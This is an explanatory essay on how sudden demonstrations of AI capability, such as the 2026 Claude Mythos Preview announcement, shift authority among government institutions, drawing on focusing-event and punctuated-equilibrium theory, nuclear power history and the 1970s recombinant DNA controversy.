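# How capability shocks change which institutions govern AI

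## What a capability shock is and how it can move authority

A capability shock is a sudden, credible demonstration that an AI system can do something with serious consequences, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It can start a contest over which public institution should deal with the danger, and the winner may gain new authority. Political scientists have studied similar contests after oil spills, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

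One such contest ran through the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. Anthropic's researchers called it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The US Commerce Department already had an office for testing such models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but by May the national cyber director, a White House official, had proposed a separate testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* account of the quarrel between Commerce and the president's national security aides. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking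 and hacking agency, decides which models are powerful enough to come under a new testing scheme.

### Shocks, accidents, trends and forecasts

In a capability shock, people learn that an AI system can do something they didn't know it could, such as find flaws in widely used software or help someone design a pathogen. The damage may lie entirely in the future, whereas an accident, such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, or a deliberate attack has already done damage. An attack can also be a capability shock if it reveals an ability nobody knew an AI system had.

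A forecast does not demonstrate a capability. An expert can warn officials that models will soon break into banks, but other experts can argue the opposite. A test result is harder to dismiss, but only if people believe it, which is why the definition includes the word "credible".

Capability shocks are hard to distinguish from trends because AI systems improve all the time. The British government's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 with progressively harder tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported a step up over earlier models, though performance was already rising fast. For *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found a major advance in developing exploits, or turning known flaws into usable attacks. Mythos therefore continued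 the trend but also rose above it. Whether such an advance is a shock depends partly on its size and partly on whether it crosses a level that matters to people in government.

In *During Disaster* (2021), a study of COVID-19, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues argue that indicators, such as case counts, and events, such as earthquakes, lie on a continuum rather than in separate categories. When indicators pile up fast enough, officials and the public start to treat them as a single event. The researchers also sort crises by how long they last, and they expect long ones to open several opportunities for new policy. AI may belong with the long ones, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the capabilities of Mythos by early May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

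### Focusing events

John Kingdon, a political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for the push that makes officials notice a problem. A disaster could qualify, but so could a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland argued in a paper for a 2018 workshop that this was too broad. Under his own 1997 definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same moment. Birkland spoke of *potential* focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will draw.

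DeLeo and colleagues assessed whether COVID-19 met this definition. The table compares their findings with the same test applied to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) whose maker announces a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it.

| Element | COVID-19 in the United States | A model announced by its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | No | For the public, but not for the maker |
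| Relatively rare | Yes | Doubtful |
| Harmful, or revealing future harm | Yes, both | Possible harm only |
| Concentrated on a place or community | No | Partly |
| Known to officials and public together | No, officials knew first | Depends on who had early access |

The company's choice of date matters because it lets the company describe the problem first. DeLeo and colleagues note that claims of surprise help those responsible after a disaster, since they can blame chance. A developer that has spent weeks testing its model cannot claim surprise, but it can shape how others first understand the problem. Anthropic announced the danger and a remedy on the same day. The remedy, Project Glasswing, is a programme that uses Mythos to help secure important software. Such an announcement also serves the company's commercial interest, so sceptics have reason to discount it until outsiders such as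 the AI Security Institute confirm the claim.

Software is everywhere, so in principle the harm from hacking is too. That harm still partly meets the concentration element, which includes the phrase "community of interest", because some users are far more exposed than others. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), singles out rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need help.

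Government testing of AI models before release affects the last element. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI and its predecessor have had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. Such agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release. The June order adds a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The better these schemes work, the earlier officials will learn of the next dangerous ability, and the less it will resemble a focusing event. That is probably good for preparation, but it also reduces the pressure that comes from officials and voters becoming alarmed at the same time, and it gives officials time to play down a danger.

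A maker's announcement meets only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but it can still matter. COVID-19 lacked most of the definition's five elements and still dominated the agenda of Congress and the press in 2020. The elements are better read as features that add force to an event than as conditions it must meet, and "capability shock" is a safer name than "focusing event" for what happens in AI.

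### Windows, images and venues

A focusing event helps explain why officials look at a problem, and Kingdon's *policy window* concerns what they do next. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations from 1972. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted these into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn about them through statistics, evaluations of existing programmes and focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may develop long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream contains the party balance in government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive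 it. A window opens when the three streams come together, and for a short time an advocate can attach a waiting proposal to a fresh problem.

The measures a government adopts after a shock are often older than the shock. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), many of the ideas his White House was discussing in May 2026 had been in that order.

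Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why the same institutions leave most policies almost unchanged for years and then overturn a few. Their theory, *punctuated equilibrium*, starts from limited attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so the rest go to communities of specialists (agency staff, committee members, companies) who make small adjustments away from publicity. Baumgartner and Jones call a community dominated by a single interest a *policy monopoly*. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) write in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* that a monopoly depends on a definite set of institutions responsible for the issue and a simple idea that justifies the arrangement to outsiders.

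A *policy image* is the way people commonly understand an issue, and it mixes facts with emotional appeal. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. Officials can likewise choose among images of AI, treating it as an industry to promote, a scientific field that needs good measurement, or a security threat.

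A *venue* is an institution with the authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, a legislature or a court. Each venue has its own participants and language, so the same question can get different answers in different venues. Advocates use these differences through *venue shopping*, which means moving an issue from an institution that is likely to refuse to one that is likely to agree. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that the divided American system is unusually open to this, because a campaign that fails in Congress may succeed in the states, and the reverse. An issue's image and its venue also affect each other. An image of danger draws in new institutions, which then have reason to keep describing the issue as dangerous.

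### From a signal to a new routine

Together, these ideas give a rough sequence of six steps by which a demonstration may change which institutions hold authority. Any step can fail, and governments take some of them out of order.

A capability shock begins with a signal, when somebody shows what a system can do. Who shows it matters because a developer, a government tester, an academic group and a criminal have different motives and access to evidence. The signal is weak if only its sender can check it.

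The next step is attention, which reinforces itself, as Baumgartner and colleagues show using American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, the share of citizens who named it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three led the others. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to the specialists.

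Attention alone changes little if people cannot agree on what the problem is. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute to the many rival advocates who each promote their own account of the problem. The third step is therefore a change of image, in which one account prevails. After Mythos, the prevailing account treated AI as a computer security problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the June order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. Had the model's most alarming skill been in virology, health agencies would have had the stronger case for authority.

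When a capability shock changes the image of AI, new institutions feel qualified to act and claim authority over it. Some claims come from agencies with relevant skills, and others from officials who believe the institution in charge is too slow. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that in May 2026 the Treasury Secretary was privately complaining about the pace of the response to Mythos and disagreeing with the national cyber director over their roles. An agency head need not be power-hungry to do this, since by that account Bessent was concerned about the safety of critical infrastructure and the financial system.

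Somebody then has to settle the claims, usually through a statute, an order, or a formal interpretation of an existing legal power. The response can be smaller than it looks. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters send more money to existing institutions without examining whether those institutions work.

Finally, the institution that gains authority builds routines. It hires people, signs access agreements, writes tests and gets used to being consulted. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute much of a crisis's long-run effect to this stage, because new institutions remain after the public has moved on. In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Routines can also begin before the formal instrument. People familiar with the matter told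 Defense One that the NSA was already testing Mythos in May, weeks before the order gave it a formal role (*‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026).

### Friction, with invented numbers

*Institutional friction* is the resistance to action that comes from rules, habits and the need for agreement. It explains how a government can ignore a problem for a long time and then do a great deal at once. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to an earthquake, where pressure builds between plates until they slip, and to a sandpile, where grains fall one by one and occasionally set off a landslide.

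In a simple model with invented numbers, warnings about AI reach a government each month, and a warning of size 1 would justify hiring one inspector. Let *w* be the size of the month's warning and *A* the sum of all warnings since the government last acted. The government does nothing until *A* reaches a threshold *T*, then hires 1.6 × *A* inspectors, and *A* returns to zero. The factor of 1.6 represents overshoot caused by press coverage, officials anxious not to look slow, and agencies that join in once funding begins.

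| Month | Warning | Sum of warnings | Inspectors hired if *T* = 20 | Inspectors hired if *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 25 | 40 | 16 |

(The third column is the running total for *T* = 20. With *T* = 5 the count restarts after each round of hiring.)

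With the high threshold, seven months of warnings produce no response, and the eighth produces 40 inspectors, although all the warnings together justified only 25. Of those 25 points, 16 had built up before month 8, and that month's warning of size 9 would have fallen well short of the threshold on its own. Someone who looked only at month 8 would wrongly attribute the whole response to that warning. Accounts of real shocks are prone to the same mistake, crediting the dramatic event with the effect of pressure that built up quietly before it.

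With the low threshold, the government hires the same 40 people in four smaller rounds. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors expected a similar pattern in American government, with the public's priorities showing up more clearly in institutions that have less friction. They found that the degree of friction accounted for most of the pattern in their data. A president who can act by signature has a lower threshold than a Congress that needs majorities in two chambers, which is one reason the first formal response to a shock is often an executive order.

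The model shows when a government acts and how much it does, but not who receives the 40 inspectors. That depends on the image that prevails when the threshold is crossed. The delay and the jump come from the theory, but the overshoot is an added assumption, and a government could just as well do too little.

### How jurisdiction moves

*Jurisdiction* is an institution's recognised authority over a subject. It may rest on a statute, an executive order or practice. When a government transfers or creates jurisdiction in response to a shock, the change is a *reactive reallocation*.

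A statute is the slowest way to move authority and usually the most durable, because undoing it takes another statute. It can also impose duties on private companies. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to oil spills.

An executive order is faster, and the president can use it to direct agencies that already exist. Executive Order 14409 shows its limits. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and available money, and it does not change the authority Congress has granted them. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. A later president can also cancel an order in a day, as happened to Biden's.

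Officials may instead reinterpret existing laws on exports, procurement or fraud to cover AI, even if AI does not appear in their text. This requires no vote, but those it harms may challenge it in court. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company said it would not meet certain Pentagon demands, and Anthropic filed legal complaints in response.

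Informal practice is the hardest route to observe. An agency gains jurisdiction when companies start to call it first, and loses it when someone higher up tells it to keep quiet. CAISI's early standing came largely from voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, within days of announcing new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the centre took down the web page about them. Uren, citing the *Post*, gives White House "sensitivity" as the reason. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent in June, raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. Such an instruction can take effect without any change to a statute or published order, so anyone who tracks authority only through legal texts will miss it.

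### Two tests of durability

Oversight that a government creates in a hurry may not last, and it may not suit the next danger. These two weaknesses need separate tests.

A gain in authority lasts if the institution keeps that authority, its staff and its money after attention fades. An agency can keep its legal role but lose the people who carry it out. The June order expands the formal role of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects government networks, by giving it a share of the testing work. But the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, points out that the administration had already cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

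An institution is a good fit if it can handle risks other than the one that prompted its creation. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, which suits the danger that Mythos revealed. Uren notes that AI companies also worry about their models helping with biological and chemical weapons, and that the NSA's expertise lies elsewhere. An institution might handle this wider range of risks by starting with a broad staff and mandate, or by being able to add specialists without a new law.

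Oversight is *durable* if it passes both tests and *brittle* if it fails either one. A permanent, well-funded office that can examine only hacking skills is brittle, and so is a broad office that the next president abolishes. The tests may conflict, because a narrow mandate provokes less opposition and is easier to defend at budget time, while a broad one overlaps with the work of other agencies.

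Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 to learn what makes reform last. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing legal mandates and forums but rarely create new ones, and that reform survives when enough important actors have an interest in keeping it. These cases suggest that what an institution could do before a shock deserves as much attention as what it received afterwards, though three cases chosen for their variety cannot prove a rule.

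Five facts are needed to apply all this to a particular shock:

- What exactly did someone demonstrate, and who confirmed it?
- Who held authority over the matter beforehand, whether by law or by habit?
- Which institutions claimed it afterwards, and on what image of the problem did they rely?
- By what instrument did authority move, if it moved at all?
- What can the new holder still not see or do?

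The last of these is the easiest to overlook, because a new mandate usually lists an institution's tasks but not its blind spots. In the summer of 2026, for example, the NSA's director could decide which models counted as covered frontier models, but developers could decline to submit theirs, and the order gave the agency no power to stop a release.

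## Do shocks change policy? What the research found

Political scientists have studied the effects of shocks in two ways. Some trace press coverage and congressional action after particular disasters. Others look for patterns across thousands of budget decisions. Both groups find that policy tends to change in bursts, but their work gives less support to the common belief that a single dramatic event is enough to cause one.

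### Disasters and the groups that were ready for them

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and asked why some disasters draw far more attention than others. He measured attention through news coverage and testimony at congressional hearings. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, he attributes rises in attention to media coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, the number of groups that speak up, and the tone in which they discuss existing policy.

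This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, even though hurricanes also kill people and destroy towns. Birkland attributes this to the more active politics around earthquakes. Seismologists and engineers formed an organised community with ideas about building codes and research, and from 1977 they had a federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. No comparable group of specialists pressed Congress to prevent hurricane damage.

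The testimony reflects this difference. At hurricane hearings, witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. At earthquake hearings, they talked mostly about relief when discussing a specific earthquake and about the federal programme otherwise. So even in the better-organised field, a recent disaster shifted attention towards emergency money, and witnesses focused on prevention in quieter periods.

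Oil spills and nuclear accidents involve companies that can be blamed, so they produce open conflict. Environmental groups had wanted stricter liability for oil spills for years before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and the spill gave them pictures of blackened shoreline that the industry could not explain away. Nuclear accidents were harder to use because supporters and opponents of nuclear power were both well organised by 1979, and the harm at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was mostly invisible. Opponents cited the melted fuel, while supporters cited how little radiation had escaped.

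Whether a disaster leads to a law depends partly on whether an organised group already has a proposal and whether an equally organised opponent can offer another interpretation of the event.

### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

Baumgartner and Jones based much of their theory of punctuated equilibrium on the history of American civilian nuclear power. Most of the transfer of authority over the industry happened before the Three Mile Island accident, although accounts often focus on the accident.

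In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and, to oversee it, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with members from both chambers. Power Magazine, a trade publication, calls the result an "atomic autocracy". In 1951 the Senate gave three members of the joint committee seats on its appropriations committee for atomic matters, so they helped fund the nuclear policy they wrote. The House resisted a similar arrangement. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it gave most of its money and attention to developing weapons and reactors.

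In the late 1960s, utilities rushed to order reactors, which brought larger plants to many more communities, and environmental protection became a major political cause. Baumgartner and Jones sorted decades of magazine articles on nuclear power by whether their titles were favourable or critical. They found that coverage turned from mostly favourable to mostly critical around the end of the 1960s, so the policy image had begun to change ten years before the accident.

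Opponents then contested licences at the commission's own hearings and took the issue to institutions outside the old circle. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed reactors. State governments joined in, and congressional committees with no stake in the industry held hearings. In 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. In 1977 Congress stripped the joint committee of its powers and divided them among other committees. Both halves of the original monopoly were therefore gone before the accident.

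Regulation followed a similar timetable. Benson (2022), in *Uranium Triangle*, measured the regulatory burden on the nuclear industry and found a turning point around 1970, when new requirements multiplied and licences to build and run reactors began to take longer. From the 1970s, liberal states were more likely to join federal licensing cases as intervenors, formal parties who can raise objections. The more heavily a state intervened, the longer the licence tended to take. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, also describes the industry's growing difficulties during the 1970s.

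France also had substantial anti-nuclear groups, but its courts were weaker, power was less divided, and the government relied heavily on its own experts. Opponents had few other institutions to turn to, and the French programme continued. The American change owed much to the number of places where critics could take their case.

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. A presidential commission investigated, and the regulator then tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The regulator did not approve construction of another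 new reactor until 2012.

These were large changes, but it is hard to separate the accident's effect from trends already under way. Growth in electricity demand had slowed since the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs had risen. Utilities placed their last reactor orders of the period in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 onwards. The accident may have ended any chance of recovery, but there is no way to test this. It clearly changed how companies ran their plants, but it came too late to explain why the Atomic Energy Commission lost its authority.

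### Measuring bursts in budgets

Case histories leave room for argument about causes, so Baumgartner, Jones and others also looked for bursts of change in government budgets. They calculate how much each budget line, such as airports or care for the elderly, changes from one year to the next in percentage terms. If officials adjusted spending smoothly in response to many small, unrelated pressures, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If officials ignore most problems and then overreact to a few, most changes should be tiny, few should be moderate, and some should be enormous.

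*Kurtosis* measures how far a distribution has this shape. For *n* budget changes *x*, with mean *m*, it is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance:

kurtosis = [ Σ(*x* − *m*)⁴ / *n* ] ÷ [ Σ(*x* − *m*)² / *n* ]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The fourth power gives a few extreme values great influence, so one odd budget line can dominate the result. Researchers therefore often prefer *L-kurtosis*, which uses ordinary distances. Draw four changes at random and put them in order, *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c* ≤ *d*. Then draw two more, *y* and *z*. With E for the average over all possible draws:

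L-kurtosis = ¼ E[(*d* − *a*) − 3(*c* − *b*)] ÷ ½ E|*y* − *z*|

The value is high when the two middle draws are usually close together and the two outer draws are usually far apart. It cannot exceed 1, and the value for a normal distribution is 0.123.

Suppose a government has twenty budget lines. Nine grow by 1%, nine shrink by 1%, one grows by 20% and one shrinks by 20%. The kurtosis is 9.6 and the L-kurtosis is 0.71, both far above the values for a normal distribution, because two lines account for nearly all the variance.

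Real budgets can look almost as lopsided. *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) studied four countries that had moved towards or away from democracy to test two opposing ideas. Autocrats might adjust spending more smoothly because they face fewer obstacles, or they might overlook problems until these become dangerous because they hear less from a free press, opposition parties and independent groups.

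| Country | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–06 and 2010–14 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–72 and 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–78 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–85 and 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–10 | 0.321 |
| Malta | British rule, to 1921 | 0.652 | Self-government, 1922–36 | 0.569 |

Every value is far above 0.123, and in each country the figure is lower in the freer period. In Malta it fell again, to 0.499, in 2001–11, long after independence. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that the better information in freer periods matters more than an autocrat's freedom to act. If they are right, secrecy contributes to bursts of policy change, and a government that stops its own AI testers from publishing results would probably react later and more abruptly.

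The differences are modest, however, and depend on the measure used. Ordinary kurtosis is sensitive to a few extreme values, and in Brazil it went the other way, rising from 87 to 231 in the freer period. The gaps between countries are also larger than the gaps between regimes, since Russia's less free budgets came closer to the normal curve than Turkey's freer ones.

Jones, Baumgartner and others had already found the same general shape in European and North American democracies. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) describes it with a power function, in which larger changes are rarer but still more common than a bell curve predicts. In most of the systems they studied, increases came in sharper bursts than cuts, and local budgets changed more smoothly than national ones. Differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions. Other work in this tradition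 finds higher kurtosis at later stages of the policy process, when a proposal has passed more obstacles.

This is good evidence that governments respond unevenly, but it reveals very little about particular shocks. Kurtosis does not depend on the order of the yearly budget changes, so it cannot predict the next burst or show whether a disaster preceded the last one. Baumgartner and colleagues read high kurtosis as a sign of friction, but a war, a change of government or a bookkeeping change can also produce a very large jump. They tried to remove the effect of redefined budget categories, and found the same pattern in Brazil and Turkey after leaving out years of economic turmoil.

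Budgets also measure money, which is only part of authority. Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the National Security Agency a large say over AI testing without appropriating any money, so a study of budget lines could miss that change completely.

### Shocks that nobody remembers

Studies of individual events have a different weakness. Researchers tend to choose famous events, and an event often becomes famous because of what followed. Suppose 100 alarming events occur and 10 lead to a new law. A historian who works from memory might study 9 of those 10 and only 3 of the other 90, and would conclude that three-quarters of shocks change the law, when the true figure is one in ten.

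Birkland reduced this problem by studying whole classes of disaster, including ones that drew little attention. He wrote of *potential* focusing events for the same reason. Arguments about AI usually rest on a few well-known cases, often Chernobyl. Within five months of the reactor explosion there in April 1986, governments agreed two binding conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear events, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

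The comparison also suggests why the two accidents had different effects. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed many borders, the Soviet Union had no legal duty to warn its neighbours, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had the experts and the standing to draft a treaty that both Cold War blocs would accept. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the most obvious gap in the law had been closed for 25 years. Comparing the two accidents is more informative than studying Chernobyl alone, but they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

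### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who work on AI policy often speak of a *warning shot*, an event in which AI visibly causes serious but not catastrophic damage. Many expect one to make strict rules possible. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that after the 1979 nuclear accident the public became much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded more regulation. It concludes that people concerned about AI should try to influence the media before a warning shot occurs. Benson's dates complicate the essay's account of the accident, since regulation had already been tightening for nearly a decade. But they somewhat strengthen its case for acting early, because critics had spent those years changing how Americans saw nuclear power.

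*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House study of past crises, makes the fullest case that crises are an opportunity. It argues that ordinary diplomacy has failed because the United States does not want to constrain its own industry by treaty, China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models, and private investment far exceeds regulators' budgets. In a crisis, it argues, leaders have less time, opponents find it harder to block action, and cooperation starts to look like the better choice.

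The strongest example Wilkinson and colleagues give is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks failed in all the major economies at once and every government had a reason to cooperate. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a single day, Britain centralised its response to cyber attacks, but little changed internationally because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim that crises reliably produce good rules. They want governments to draft treaty texts now, agree on unacceptable risks, and give AI safety institutes formal powers for use in an emergency.

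In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that anyone should plan around a wake-up call. He worries first that one may never come in a useful form. If safeguards stop amateurs, the earliest successful misuse may come from a determined group and therefore be very large. He thinks near misses rarely make headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly for any month to look like a crisis.

People could also fail to recognise a shock as an AI problem. After a cyber attack, the public sees failed power grids and ransom notes, and investigators may need months to establish that AI helped. By then officials will have tightened the security of the targets and moved on. A pathogen's origin is even harder to trace, as the long argument over COVID-19 showed. Leicht also fears that the first big event will concern something minor, such as a deepfake that causes a market panic, and that politicians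 will settle their positions around it. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940.

Wilkinson and colleagues treat preparation as what decides whether a crisis produces good rules. They ask governments to rehearse how they will explain an AI crisis, to avoid blaming the wrong cause. Leicht agrees that shocks can help and that preparation matters, but he would prepare differently, with more capacity to trace harm back to AI and alliances with unions and other groups that might suddenly become important. He objects to ready-made plans because they depend on guessing the right crisis.

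Claude Mythos had harmed nobody when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, but the announcement led to an executive order in eight weeks. This is evidence against the claim that near misses don't change policy. A demonstration also avoids the problem of attribution, because everyone knows from the start that an AI system is involved. There is also evidence against the idea that only the first shock matters, since Mythos could still move authority to new institutions more than three years after ChatGPT made AI a mainstream political subject. Leicht was more accurate in expecting area-specific responses, since the June order deals mainly with cybersecurity.

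The two sides are also partly discussing different outcomes. Wilkinson and colleagues hope for binding international agreements, which require rival governments to want the same thing at the same time, while the June order required only one president's signature.

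## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s and the National Institutes of Health

Gene splicing, like Claude Mythos, alarmed people before it had harmed anyone. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join the DNA of unrelated species, and several who worked on the technique warned that it might produce dangerous microbes. By June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, had become the technique's de facto regulator, though Congress never passed a law giving the agency that role.

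### A new way to move genes

Breeders can combine genes only from closely related species. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces with matching ends will join, even if one comes from a toad and the other from a bacterium. Researchers can use the enzyme to open a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, insert a foreign gene and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the new gene every time it divides. Biologists call the joined molecule *recombinant DNA*.

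With many copies of a single gene, researchers could find out what it did, and bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might one day make insulin cheaply. But most laboratories used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and can swap genes with disease-causing bacteria, so a strain with an added toxin gene might spread if it escaped.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. His student Janet Mertz described the plans at a course on Long Island, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

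Molecular biologists' lab habits gave some grounds for worry. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH during the controversy, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many of them had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

### The letters and the pause

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed their letter in September.

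The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues for a day in April 1974. Their proposals appeared in *Science* that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), signed by eleven people, including Boyer and Cohen. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

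*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a later US bioethics commission, reports that nobody is known to have broken the voluntary pause. The pause was easy to keep in some respects because it covered a narrow set of experiments in a field where people knew each other's work, and the planned meeting gave it a likely end. The warning was also easy to believe because the signatories were asking to delay their own research.

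### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from abroad, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had made the final choice of guests. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended.

The participants mostly discussed how to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. *Physical containment* meant better laboratories. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner argued for *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might treat an accident and suggested that the secretary of labour might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the work themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement,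 and the next day only four or five people voted against it. Two of them, Cohen and James Watson, had signed the 1974 letter.

The new NIH committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, first met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks and compulsory showers. For some work they also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The NIH banned a few experiments, such as those with genes for potent toxins.

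### Why a research funder

The NIH already had expert committees of working scientists judging research proposals, so biologists were used to accepting their decisions. It could also withhold grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines, which gave it leverage without a new statute. Scientists had also asked for the NIH by name in 1974, before any other institution had made a serious claim to govern the research.

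Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations because the NIH could revise them quickly as evidence came in. Laws would have been slower to change, and biologists feared that legislators would treat guesses about risk as settled facts.

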